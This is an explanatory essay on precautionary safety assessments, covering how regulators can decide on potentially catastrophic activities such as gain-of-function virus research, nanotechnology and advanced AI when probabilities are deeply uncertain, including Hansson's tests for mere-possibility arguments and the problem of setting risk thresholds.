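# Precautionary safety assessments: making policy when the risk of catastrophe is deeply uncertain

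## What a precautionary safety assessment is and what problem it answers

A precautionary safety assessment is a procedure for deciding what to do about an activity that might cause a catastrophe when nobody can put a reliable probability on the outcome. The assessor asks whether the risk is above the level society should accept. If it is, protective measures follow; otherwise, the activity may go ahead and the usual weighing of costs and benefits resumes. The name is a description rather than an established term. The parts of the procedure come from work by philosophers, lawyers and regulators, mostly on the "precautionary principle". In work on technology policy, Stirling (2016) used a similar term, "precautionary forms of appraisal", and set out to reconcile these with conventional risk assessment.

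In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) imagines a policymaker who faces a new technology, or a line of research into novel pathogens, that some experts call potentially catastrophic while others doubt that disaster is possible. She could do nothing, ban it or set safety limits, and the expert testimony does not settle which she should choose.

Regulators of artificial intelligence are in this position now. A United Nations expert panel said in July 2026 that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but that the evidence lags behind the technology, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. Researchers also disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, according to a passage from the second International AI Safety Report that appears in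 The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The Korea Times' editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) treats this lack of consensus as a reason for prudence rather than alarm. Regulators could take the disagreement as a reason for either, and they have to act before it is resolved.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and catastrophe

Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense, for situations where they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, recounts a classic experiment with two urns, one holding equal numbers of red and blue balls and the other holding both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to back. Betting on the first urn involves risk, while betting on the second involves uncertainty. Farber adds that real situations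 are often worse than the second urn, as if it might also contain green balls or the prize might never arrive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reserves the word "ignorance" for situations like these, where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

Deep uncertainty covers everything past the first urn: the evidence does not support a single reliable probability for the outcomes that matter, and perhaps not a full list of them. John Maynard Keynes's examples, in 1937, were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years on. Catastrophes tend to fall into this category because they are either unprecedented or so rare that the record is thin. (In everyday use "risk" means any chance of harm, and phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "risk threshold" keep that looser sense.)

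No agreed threshold separates a catastrophe from a large ordinary loss. Phillips-Robins reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Fisher and Sandberg (2022) call a global catastrophic risk serious if it is likely to harm tens of millions or to cost trillions of dollars. An MIT-led survey of 272 AI experts, reported in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, used a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper sets a far lower threshold for a major AI-enabled terrorist incident, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He and his co-authors took those figures from certain AI laws.

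The highest of these thresholds is more than 100,000 times the lowest, measured in deaths, so any headline figure depends on which threshold is used. The MIT respondents gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under current trajectories. They would presumably have given lower probabilities if the question had been about tens of millions of deaths.

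Two rules are often discussed for choosing under these conditions. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Maximin ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins gives an example in which the two rules lead to different decisions. Trials have found a heart drug safe, and it will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that it has a hidden, serious long-term harm to millions. Suppose, for illustration, that the drug saves 5,000 lives and the hidden harm would injure two million people. The expected number of injuries is 0.00001 × 2,000,000 = 20, so a regulator who maximises expected value approves the drug. Under maximin she rejects it, because two million injuries is the worst possible outcome. She may not know the probability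 needed to calculate expected value. Maximin avoids that problem but ignores even the probabilities she does know, and Farber calls it "a blunt tool" where precaution is expensive.

Some economists and lawyers deny that regulators ever lack a probability. Phillips-Robins argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, and he wants agencies to keep to quantified benefit-cost analysis, adding a qualitative case where the numbers are shaky. The core of his argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that people act as if they had assigned probabilities, whether or not they admit it. A New Yorker may insist that nobody can know how likely a terrorist attack on the subway is tomorrow, but if she still takes the train to work, she must think the chance is negligible. On this view, policymakers also act as if they had assigned a probability, even when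 they do nothing, because doing nothing is a choice.

This argument establishes less than Phillips-Robins wants. An observer can infer a probability from any decision, but the evidence may not favour that probability over one ten times as large, and deep uncertainty is a claim about the evidence. He quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who says one could extract from a political scientist a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks whether anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers should respond to bad estimates by making better ones. That is sound advice when there is a record to learn from, but it gives a regulator little help with a technology that has none.

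### The precautionary principle

Most thinking about how to act without reliable probabilities belongs to the debate over the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a harm is no reason to delay protection against it. Asbestos is a standard example. Regulators disregarded the chance of lung disease while a causal link was unproven, and by the time the proof arrived it was too late to prevent much of the damage. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) identifies the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as the first international text to mention the principle explicitly. Many formulations have followed, and the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* acknowledges that none is universally accepted.

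Versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure, which the philosophers Sandin and Manson laid out around the turn of the century. The harm condition states what kind of damage matters, such as serious or irreversible damage. The knowledge condition states how much evidence is needed that the damage could occur. The third part is the response required when both conditions hold. Changing any part produces a different principle, which is why people who claim to favour precaution can disagree about nearly every actual case.

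The usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The IPCC (2007) notes that the climate convention of the same year has very similar wording. Such a rule removes an excuse for inaction but leaves open whether and how to act.

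Strong versions of the precautionary principle add a duty to act and usually move the burden of proof. The scientists, lawyers and activists who met at the Wingspread conference in 1998 agreed that precautionary measures should follow a threat of harm even without an established causal link, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe global harm to health or the environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, whose potential harm they consider more contained and better understood.

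UNESCO's 2005 wording falls between these. It calls for action to avoid or diminish harm that is morally unacceptable and "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar class it as moderate because under it the possibility of grave harm is a reason to take measures but does not justify every measure, however burdensome.

Both the weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle are unsatisfactory for a regulator. The weak version permits her to act but gives no guidance on when to do so. The strong version can block every option. For example, research into novel pathogens might cause the next pandemic or supply the tools to stop it, so she cannot obtain proof that either allowing or forbidding the work is safe. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that most experts do not think the principle requires bans or a reversed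 burden of proof. Experts and institutions could not agree on how to determine when precautionary measures should apply.

Dissatisfaction with the principle also led to UnPrEDICT, an Oxford research project for which the European Research Council gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom a €2 million grant in August 2015. The project aimed to find what Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) calls "a superior alternative". Bostrom gave two reasons for seeking an alternative. First, the principle calls for deeper investigation until the scientific uncertainty clears, but in some fields the investigation is itself dangerous. A field experiment in geoengineering is one example, and the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, adds gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study them.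 Second, the principle takes no account of moral uncertainty. Many decisions depend more on what people owe to future generations, or on how steeply to discount later harms, than on any open scientific question.

UnPrEDICT produced much work, including Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a framework for thinking about plausible but uncertain risks that stresses global coordination. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021, still listed the decision framework as a future deliverable. Both of Bostrom's complaints also apply to a precautionary safety assessment, because it calls for new evidence and its threshold rests on a value judgement.

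### The procedure in five steps

Suppose a laboratory asks for a licence to make a strain of bird flu more transmissible, in the hope of designing better vaccines. A regulator would carry out a precautionary safety assessment of the request as follows.

1. She lists the feared outcomes. The virus might escape with an infected worker, a thief might take it, or the published method might let others make it. An outcome that never reaches the list gets no protection. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that novel and highly uncertain risks are the kind that such cut-offs exclude.

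2. She strikes out the outcomes that are merely possible. Someone can always tell a story in which an activity ends in ruin, and what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls a mere-possibility argument goes straight from the story to a conclusion about what to do. To stay on the list, an outcome needs some scientific support. The bioethicist David Resnik suggests criteria such as coherence, analogy and precedence, and he stresses that plausible does not mean probable: a threat can pass this test and still be very unlikely.

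3. She compares the remaining risk with a threshold. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the intuition: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So the threshold for a pandemic should be lower than the threshold for a factory fire. Beth Barnes, who heads the AI evaluation group METR, offered an informal threshold when she said that she would expect the world to reject "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner. Farber describes a more formal device, a reliability constraint, under which a policy must keep the odds of specified bad outcomes below a set level.

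4. If the risk passes the threshold, she chooses measures in proportion to it. These could be stricter containment, a weakened strain, limits on publication or, if nothing else suffices, refusal. Precaution does not necessarily mean a ban, as the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) makes clear. Resnik asks that measures be effective, cost-effective, consistent and proportional to the threat. Cost therefore matters here, though not as the sole test: the European Commission's position, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites, is that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

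5. She revises the decision as evidence arrives. Planners who work under deep uncertainty distinguish "predict-then-act", in which they forecast first and commit to a plan, from "monitor-and-adapt", in which they watch for signals and change course. Dutch flood planners use the second approach. The licence might expire after two years, or lapse if a containment test fails.

Phillips-Robins objects that the third step requires the numbers that the regulator was trying to do without. A 0.01 percent chance of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, but a 0.001 percent chance of a leak of a novel pathogen might not. He argues that a regulator needs numbers to set each threshold correctly, and that a regulator who has them may as well run a benefit-cost analysis.

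A threshold does need a scale, but checking whether a risk exceeds a threshold takes less precise evidence than a benefit-cost analysis does. Suppose expert estimates of the chance of a catastrophic escape run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected losses then differ by a factor of a hundred, and the result of a benefit-cost analysis may depend on which estimate is used. But all of the estimates exceed a threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the choice of estimate doesn't change the result of that comparison.

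This advantage disappears when some estimates fall above the threshold and others below it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) argues that anyone who cannot confidently place a possibly sentient AI system on one side of the threshold cannot confidently apply the precautionary principle to it. In such cases, the regulator also needs a rule about which estimate to use or who has to prove what.

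### Why the procedure is not absolutist

An absolutist rule forbids any risk of catastrophe, however small the risk and however large the benefit. No regulator could follow such a rule, because every option carries some chance of catastrophe. If a regulator licenses the bird-flu work, the virus may escape, and if she refuses, a natural strain may emerge when there is no vaccine.

The same deadlock arises when an analyst treats catastrophe as infinitely bad. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so every option looks equally bad. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity term in a standard risk assessment appear infinite. It proposes using the established British requirement to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable",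 which does not demand zero risk. Taleb and colleagues instead respond to potentially infinite losses by setting cost-benefit analysis aside, which is tenable, if at all, only because they limit this approach to a narrow class of global harms.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* observes that most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods to avoid being called absolutist. They can do this by ignoring small enough differences in catastrophic risk or by setting a threshold. A precautionary safety assessment uses a threshold, and invented figures for the bird-flu licence show how this affects the benefits.

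| Option | Benefit (arbitrary units) | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License the work as proposed | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| License it with stricter containment | 80 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Refuse (another laboratory may do it anyway) | 0 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the regulator rules out the proposal as it stands, despite its higher benefit. The other two options are both safe enough, so she chooses the one with the greater benefit and grants the licence with stricter containment. Refusal would be ten times safer, and a regulator who only minimised the risk of catastrophe would choose it.

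Someone maximising expected value would first have to put a number on how bad the catastrophe would be. Call this loss *L*, in the same units as the benefits. The original proposal has a higher expected value than the stricter licence when 100 − *L*/1,000 is greater than 80 − *L*/1,000,000, which is true when *L* is below about 20,000. Someone setting a threshold also has to judge how bad a catastrophe would be, but does so in advance and for a whole class of projects.

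Assessors also consider benefits when they weigh the burden of the measures and when they set the threshold, since a society may tolerate somewhat more risk for something it badly needs. Without some such limit, precaution has no natural stopping point. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe 2019) observes that existential risks seem to give a society virtually unlimited reasons to investigate and respond further, to the point where it would abandon all its other projects to manage them.

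The assessment is still precautionary because it tests for safety before it weighs benefits. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar describe the principle as putting safety ahead of gains, and only where the risk is extraordinary. The law allows for that priority. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating writes that American health and safety regulation commonly demands more protection than economic efficiency would justify, and he defends such standards against the charge of irrationality. The drawback is that, under a threshold of 1 in 100,000, an option with a 1 in 99,000 chance of catastrophe fails however much good it would do, while one with a 1 in 101,000 chance is judged on its benefits like any other.

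## Separating serious possibilities from mere ones

Before a regulator can compare a feared outcome with a threshold, she has to decide whether it is a serious possibility. This is hardest for technologies that do not exist yet. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, was a common example in the early 2000s. Its critics feared brain implants that control behaviour, robot soldiers, and self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Its enthusiasts expected cheap solar power and devices that clear clogged arteries, and cryonics companies expected it to revive people frozen after death.

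Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, points out that nobody knew whether such devices would ever be feasible or what they would look like. Engineers' methods for estimating the chance of a reactor accident were therefore little help. He adds that each camp saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions and played down the uncertainty in its own.

### Arguments from mere possibility

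Both camps argued in the same way. In Hansson's definition, people make a mere-possibility argument when they draw a conclusion from the bare fact that an act could lead to, or come before, a certain outcome. The argument has a negative form and a positive one:

- A can lead to B, and B should not happen. Therefore nobody should do A.
- A can lead to B, and B should happen. Therefore somebody should do A.

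Neither form depends on how likely B is. When challenged, people often repair such an argument by adding a claim about probability. In one of Hansson's examples, a smoker is told that cigarettes can kill him and answers that, according to the newspapers, eggs and milk can too. His friend replies that about half of all smokers die early because of smoking. For nanotechnology, this repair was often impossible because there was no record to draw on.

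A mere possibility can still be a good reason for caution. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously stop. The same form of argument is much weaker when it is used to demand an end to research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, on the grounds that they could turn out to be toxic after years of use. Those devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, whereas the man loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and it is hard to think of a disaster that would follow if he did.

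For almost any act, one can imagine a catastrophe that follows from doing it and another that follows from not doing it. One could argue that governments should stop funding nanotechnology because it could produce a weapon that kills millions. But they could also have reason to continue, because without the funding nobody may develop the treatment that would have ended the next pandemic. Hansson's own example is war, since almost any action or omission could provoke social conflicts that end in one. Because equally real possibilities support contradictory conclusions, the mere possibility of catastrophe cannot settle a decision by itself.

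The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to strong precaution by comparing it to Pascal's wager. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe his target, which he called the catastrophe principle. It requires precaution whenever nobody can rule out a catastrophic outcome. Pascal recommended Christian belief on similar grounds, since unbelievers could face eternal suffering. Pascal's critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of caution and rewards those who follow the evidence. Manson argued that any precaution could likewise lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the catastrophe principle gives people as much reason to reject a precaution as to adopt it.

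The philosopher Steve Clarke posed a dilemma for people who want to halt research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology or genetic engineering because of catastrophic scenarios. He argued that a version of the precautionary principle strong enough to justify serious restrictions leads to contradictory recommendations, while a version weak enough to avoid the contradictions does not appear to support the restrictions.

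Clarke's dilemma is convincing against any version of the precautionary principle that counts every imaginable catastrophe. A regulator who counts only credible catastrophes may find them on only one side of a decision, which gives her a reason to act that her opponents cannot simply use to argue the opposite. So she needs a principled way to tell which catastrophes are credible. Even then, some conflicts will remain. Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the contradiction returns whenever a precaution's side effects are also credible enough to count.

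### Hansson's five steps

Hansson first proposed two tests for mere-possibility arguments and later built them into a five-step procedure. One claim he discusses, that nanotechnology could lead to brain implants for controlling behaviour, serves as an example throughout.

The assessor begins by searching for possibilities that point the other way. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised, and against picking those that support a view one already holds. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, he observes that the danger of a one-sided list is greatest when well-funded or passionate groups have mobilised on only one side of an issue. So an assessor who hears about mind control should ask what else the implants could do, such as restoring disabled people's control of their limbs and the feeling in their bodies. She should also ask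 what might happen if the research were abandoned. For instance, a hostile state might develop the technology alone.

Scientists then evaluate the possibilities on the list and may refute some and make others more specific. Mind control looks weak at this stage because brain activity takes place in very compact three-dimensional structures. In 2020, Hansson knew of no credible design for a device that could interact with more than a tiny fraction of that activity without doing damage.

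A more modest worry remains, which is that brain implants could change a patient's personality. Doctors have seen such changes after operations to remove brain tumours and repair aneurysms. The changes seem to be rare with current uses of deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. But Hansson thinks the worry is reasonable when doctors stimulate other regions or try more advanced implants. Unlike a vague fear of mind control, this is a specific question about side effects that researchers can study.

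Sometimes the evaluation shows that a fear has no basis. In 1969 some people worried that a substance called polywater would convert all the water on Earth into more of itself and end life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist.

Scientists can rarely prove that something is impossible, but they can often show that it is not a serious possibility. No study could establish that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child. But researchers have found that autism is no more common among vaccinated people than among others, and nobody has been able to suggest a plausible mechanism. Hansson remarks that it is just as possible that autism comes from skipping ropes or from ice cream with strawberries, or that the vaccine protects against it.

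Assessors have to repeat the evaluation as knowledge grows. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic modification. A conference in February 1975 concluded that the dangers were manageable, and the work resumed under safeguards. Hansson believes that massive evidence has since vindicated that decision, and complains that activists and some ethicists still describe the technology as new and largely unknown. He gives blood donation as another case. In the early 1980s many countries imposed lifetime bans on donations from men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries kept it.

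The third step is to apply the two tests. In the test of alternative effects, the assessor looks for a good outcome of the same act that is at least as plausible as the bad one, and at least as urgent to bring about as the bad one is to prevent. If she finds one, the argument against the act fails. She does not need probabilities, because Hansson counts two outcomes as equally plausible if nobody can tell which is more plausible. If they are also equally urgent, they cancel out, and she has no reason either way. Restoring movement to disabled people is a good candidate for offsetting mind control, especially once scientists have found mind control hard to believe.

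Hansson also tries this test on insect-sized flying robots, which an army could use as weapons. An army could also use them for spying, and they might prevent wars if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight. A critic may reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender may answer that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't resolve the dispute, but thinks the test was worthwhile because it led both sides to examine their assumptions.

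In the test of alternative causes, the assessor asks whether the outcome is just as plausible without the act. Some critics objected that nanotechnology would open a "nano divide" between people with and without access to it. Any useful technology can do that, including whichever ones would receive the money instead, so the objection gives no reason to single out nanotechnology. The test applies equally to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, and without an outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the hope only supports research in general. The possibility of mind control is also a weak reason to single out nanotechnology, since a government that wanted to control its citizens' behaviour might use drugs or conventional electronics.

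How well these tests protect against complacency depends on what counts as "urgent". The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people should heed prophecies of doom more than prophecies of bliss, but Turner and Hartzell complain that he did not say how much more. Hansson's tests look more even-handed, but an assessor using them will rarely find a good outcome that offsets a catastrophic one, because few benefits are as urgent as preventing the deaths of millions. The exception is when the act might also prevent a catastrophe. In practice, the test of alternative effects should remove many fears of moderate harm but keep most credible fears of catastrophe.

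The assessor checks the arguments that survive for three signs of seriousness that Hansson names: the danger is novel, it has no limits in space or time, and it involves interference with a complex system in balance. The implants show some of these signs, because the brain is a complex system and the most advanced devices are new. But each implant affects one patient, so a mistake would not spread. Self-replicating machines would show all three, because they would be unlike anything engineers have built, could spread across the planet and persist, and would disturb ecosystems. Even an assessor who doubted that either technology was feasible would have more reason to monitor the machines than the implants.

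Hansson calls the last step hypothetical retrospection. The assessor imagines looking back on her decision from several possible futures and looks for a course of action she could defend in all of them. She judges the decision by what she could have known when she made it, so bad luck alone does not count against her.

Suppose she allows trials of the implants and some patients' personalities change. She could defend the decision if she had required doctors to warn and monitor patients, but hardly if she had known about the side effects and required nothing. If she instead bans the implants for fear of mind control, she would have to tell paralysed people that she had withheld a treatment because of an outcome that scientists had no idea how to produce. Monitored trials look like the best choice. But this step adds no evidence, and two assessors who weigh paralysis and personality change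 differently may still disagree.

### Proposals for a plausibility filter

Hansson's procedure leaves much to judgement and sets no threshold for when a possibility becomes serious. Other defenders of precaution have tried to describe one. New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* presents UNESCO's definition, which covers only "scientifically plausible" harm, as an attempt to answer critics of earlier versions. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this plausibility condition an "anti-paranoia requirement", and his work on climate change stresses the importance of understanding the mechanism that would cause the harm.

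The philosopher Stephen Gardiner makes realism one of four conditions for using maximin, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Decision-makers must have little or no reliable information about probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the alternatives must have unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes they consider must also be "realistic", meaning the threats are credible.

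Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a cheap precaution is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, many other rules would recommend it too, and regulators seldom have such a choice. The conditions also seem to conflict. If decision-makers have no information about an outcome's probability, it is hard to see how they could know that the outcome is realistic.

Jeroen Hopster, who writes about uncertainty in climate science, resolves the conflict by reading Gardiner's first condition more loosely, so that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. He argues that the evidence that makes an outcome a real possibility also supports at least a rough probability. His main example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. Its collapse could raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres in the long run, and would probably be irreversible past a tipping point that scientists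 struggle to locate. They might be able to say only that the chance that the sheet is already unstable is between, to use illustrative figures, 1 and 18 percent. A range that wide is a poor basis for a benefit-cost analysis, but scientists who can give one are far from ignorant of the probability.

To decide whether a possibility is real, Hopster would consider:

- how well scientists understand the mechanism
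- whether independent lines of evidence support the outcome
- how far experts agree, and how good their grounds are
- whether the system is prone to surprises
- whether anything similar has happened before.

Collapse of the ice sheet does well on most of these. In Hopster's view, the fear that 5G networks damage health does not pass, because it has no credible scientific basis.

Hopster applies this filter before he considers how bad the outcome would be. Once a threat passes the filter, a greater harm justifies action on weaker evidence. If severity were considered first, a sufficiently terrible scenario would pass without any evidence to support it. He also wants policymakers to focus on the upper end of the realistic range. If credible estimates ran from 0.001 to 10 percent, they would plan for 10 percent. This makes the filter more important, because a single estimate wrongly counted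 as credible can determine the decision.

Some writers state the filter as a probability below which decision-makers ignore a risk. They call it a *de minimis* cut-off, after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson have raised the puzzle of how people using such a cut-off should combine a probability with their doubts about it.

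Suppose a climate model gives an 18 percent chance that the ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, experts think the model is only 20 percent likely to be sound, and the cut-off for a serious possibility is 5 percent. The obvious method is to multiply the two figures, which gives 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, or 3.6 percent, so the threat would not count as serious. Carter and Peterson think this is clearly the wrong result, because doubt about the model should make people more cautious.

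Hopster defends the multiplication. He thinks Carter and Peterson reach their conclusion by letting the outcome get worse as the evidence gets weaker. If scientists distrust a forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, they may have good reason to consider two metres. But if two metres is already the worst anyone can realistically expect after allowing for those doubts, weaker evidence for it gives them less reason to take that outcome seriously.

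He is right that the outcome has to stay fixed, but the multiplication has another fault. It treats the chance of collapse as zero if the model is wrong. The full calculation is:

P(collapse) = P(model sound) × P(collapse if sound) + P(model unsound) × P(collapse if unsound)

If the chance of collapse is 10 percent when the model is unsound, the total is 0.036 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.116, or 11.6 percent, well above the cut-off. Multiplying alone gives the right answer only when the model is the sole reason to expect the outcome. That was roughly true of polywater, since there was no reason to fear it apart from the claims about its chemistry, but it is not true of an ice sheet in a warming climate. Unfortunately, the chance of collapse if the model is unsound is the figure that scientists are least able to supply.

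Price would lower the bar for taking a risk seriously as the possible damage grows, a rule he sums up as "big bang, low bar." He bases it on how much harm different errors do, and borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. When a catastrophe is possible, the people who want to set the concern aside should therefore carry the heavier burden of proof. For AI that might threaten humanity, Price suggests basing a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

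Price does not say how quickly the bar should fall as the stakes rise. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which carried seven people on its last flight. If the bar falls in proportion to the number of lives at stake, the same standard for eight billion people is about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could tell a risk of that size from no risk at all, and counting future generations among the victims would lower the bar further. Without a minimum standard of evidence, the rule lets back in all the arguments that Manson compared to Pascal's wager.

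Defenders of precaution against extreme harms need not accept that consequence. Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that precaution escapes the usual criticisms when it concerns threats whose downside could be indefinitely bad. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, one theme of which is that doubt needs grounds just as belief does. If so, making a story worse does not make it more credible. Price's rule then works best with a minimum evidence requirement like Hopster's, so that some evidence is always necessary and the amount needed beyond that falls as the stakes rise.

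### Where filters fail

A numerical cut-off, like a risk threshold, is unusable when credible estimates fall on both sides of it, as they often will under deep uncertainty. A precise estimate may not help much either. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) gives the example of low-dose radiation, where decision-makers can treat the experts' figures as known probabilities only if they are certain that the figures are accurate. Because experts have made mistakes before, a rational decision-maker allows for the chance that these figures are wrong too.

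The *Challenger* case shows how widely risk figures can differ. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but when the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed the agency's engineers, they put the chance of failure at about 1 in 100 launches, as Price recounts. Anyone who mistook the managers' target for the real risk and ignored risks below 1 in 10,000 would have dismissed a danger that the engineers put at a hundred times that cut-off. In January 1986 the shuttle exploded after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. A regulator of an untried technology has much less evidence than NASA, which had designs, test data and earlier flights to learn from.

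Qualitative filters avoid false precision, but they can admit very unlikely threats. Resnik's criteria, for example, include analogy. An advocate could argue that self-replicating machines are a serious possibility because they resemble bacteria, which exist, without having to show that engineers could build one.

Raising the standard of evidence creates what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. An assessor might require preliminary evidence that an activity will have a certain effect, and some reason to think the effect would be quite harmful. The more evidence she demands, the fewer uncertain threats qualify, until the precautionary principle no longer applies to the cases it was meant for. Even the judgement that an effect is harmful can be mistaken. For many years people thought forest fires always damaged the environment, but ecologists have since found otherwise.

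A filter also cannot catch a danger that nobody has thought of. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, but chemists did not explain how these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Until then, an assessor who required a known mechanism of harm would have cleared them.

Hansson's three signs of seriousness help somewhat because an assessor can look for them in the activity itself without having a particular harm in mind. Chlorofluorocarbons were new, lasted for decades and spread through the whole atmosphere. But many harmless inventions are also new and long-lasting. Michael King and his co-authors, whom Hansson quotes in his article on neuroethics, concede that some laboratory chemical could conceivably set off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer, but think it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis for that reason. The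 signs are a better reason to monitor an activity than to stop it.

Any filter will therefore admit some false alarms and exclude some real dangers, and someone has to decide which mistake is worse. Steel argues that how much evidence people should require before accepting a technology as safe depends partly on a value judgement about how bad unnecessary regulation is compared with harm to people or the environment. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm worry that people who systematically give more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety would end up with distorted beliefs about the world, and that this could eventually do more harm than good by damaging science.

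One answer is to use different standards for scientists and regulators, since scientists are trying to find out what is true and regulators are mainly trying to prevent harm. Peterson addresses his version of the principle only to decision-makers. A toxicologist could then report that the evidence against a chemical is weak, and a regulator could restrict it anyway, without either making a mistake.

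## Setting the level of risk that requires action

Suppose every expert agrees that the bird-flu laboratory has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. The regulator still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and further study of the virus can't settle the question. Her answer depends on who would bear the risk, whether they agreed to it and what they would get in return. People might accept the risk for a vaccine that protects them too, but reject it for a patent that enriches one company.

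Companies make a similar decision when they set a "risk appetite", the level of risk they will accept in pursuit of their objectives before they try to reduce it. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a UK House of Lords committee, records a complaint from a former head of the British Chambers of Commerce that governments generally try to manage or eliminate risk without setting an appetite for it. The committee pointed out that nobody can eliminate all risk. A government that never states a threshold therefore still tolerates some risk, and an observer could work out how much from the activities it permits. But no minister has had to defend that level, and it is likely to vary between activities.

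### Grounds for choosing a level

One way to choose a threshold is to look at the risks people already accept. Suppose 1,500 people die on the roads each year in a country of 60 million, an annual risk of 1 in 40,000 per person. It seems inconsistent to accept that risk for the convenience of driving but ban a laboratory that exposes each person to a smaller one.

However, this comparison does not account for whether the deaths happen separately or all at once. A 1 in 40,000 annual chance of killing all 60 million people gives each person the same risk as the roads do. Both risks amount to an expected 1,500 deaths a year, but only the catastrophe would end the country. Accepted everyday risks are therefore better as an upper limit on the threshold than as a guide to where to set it.

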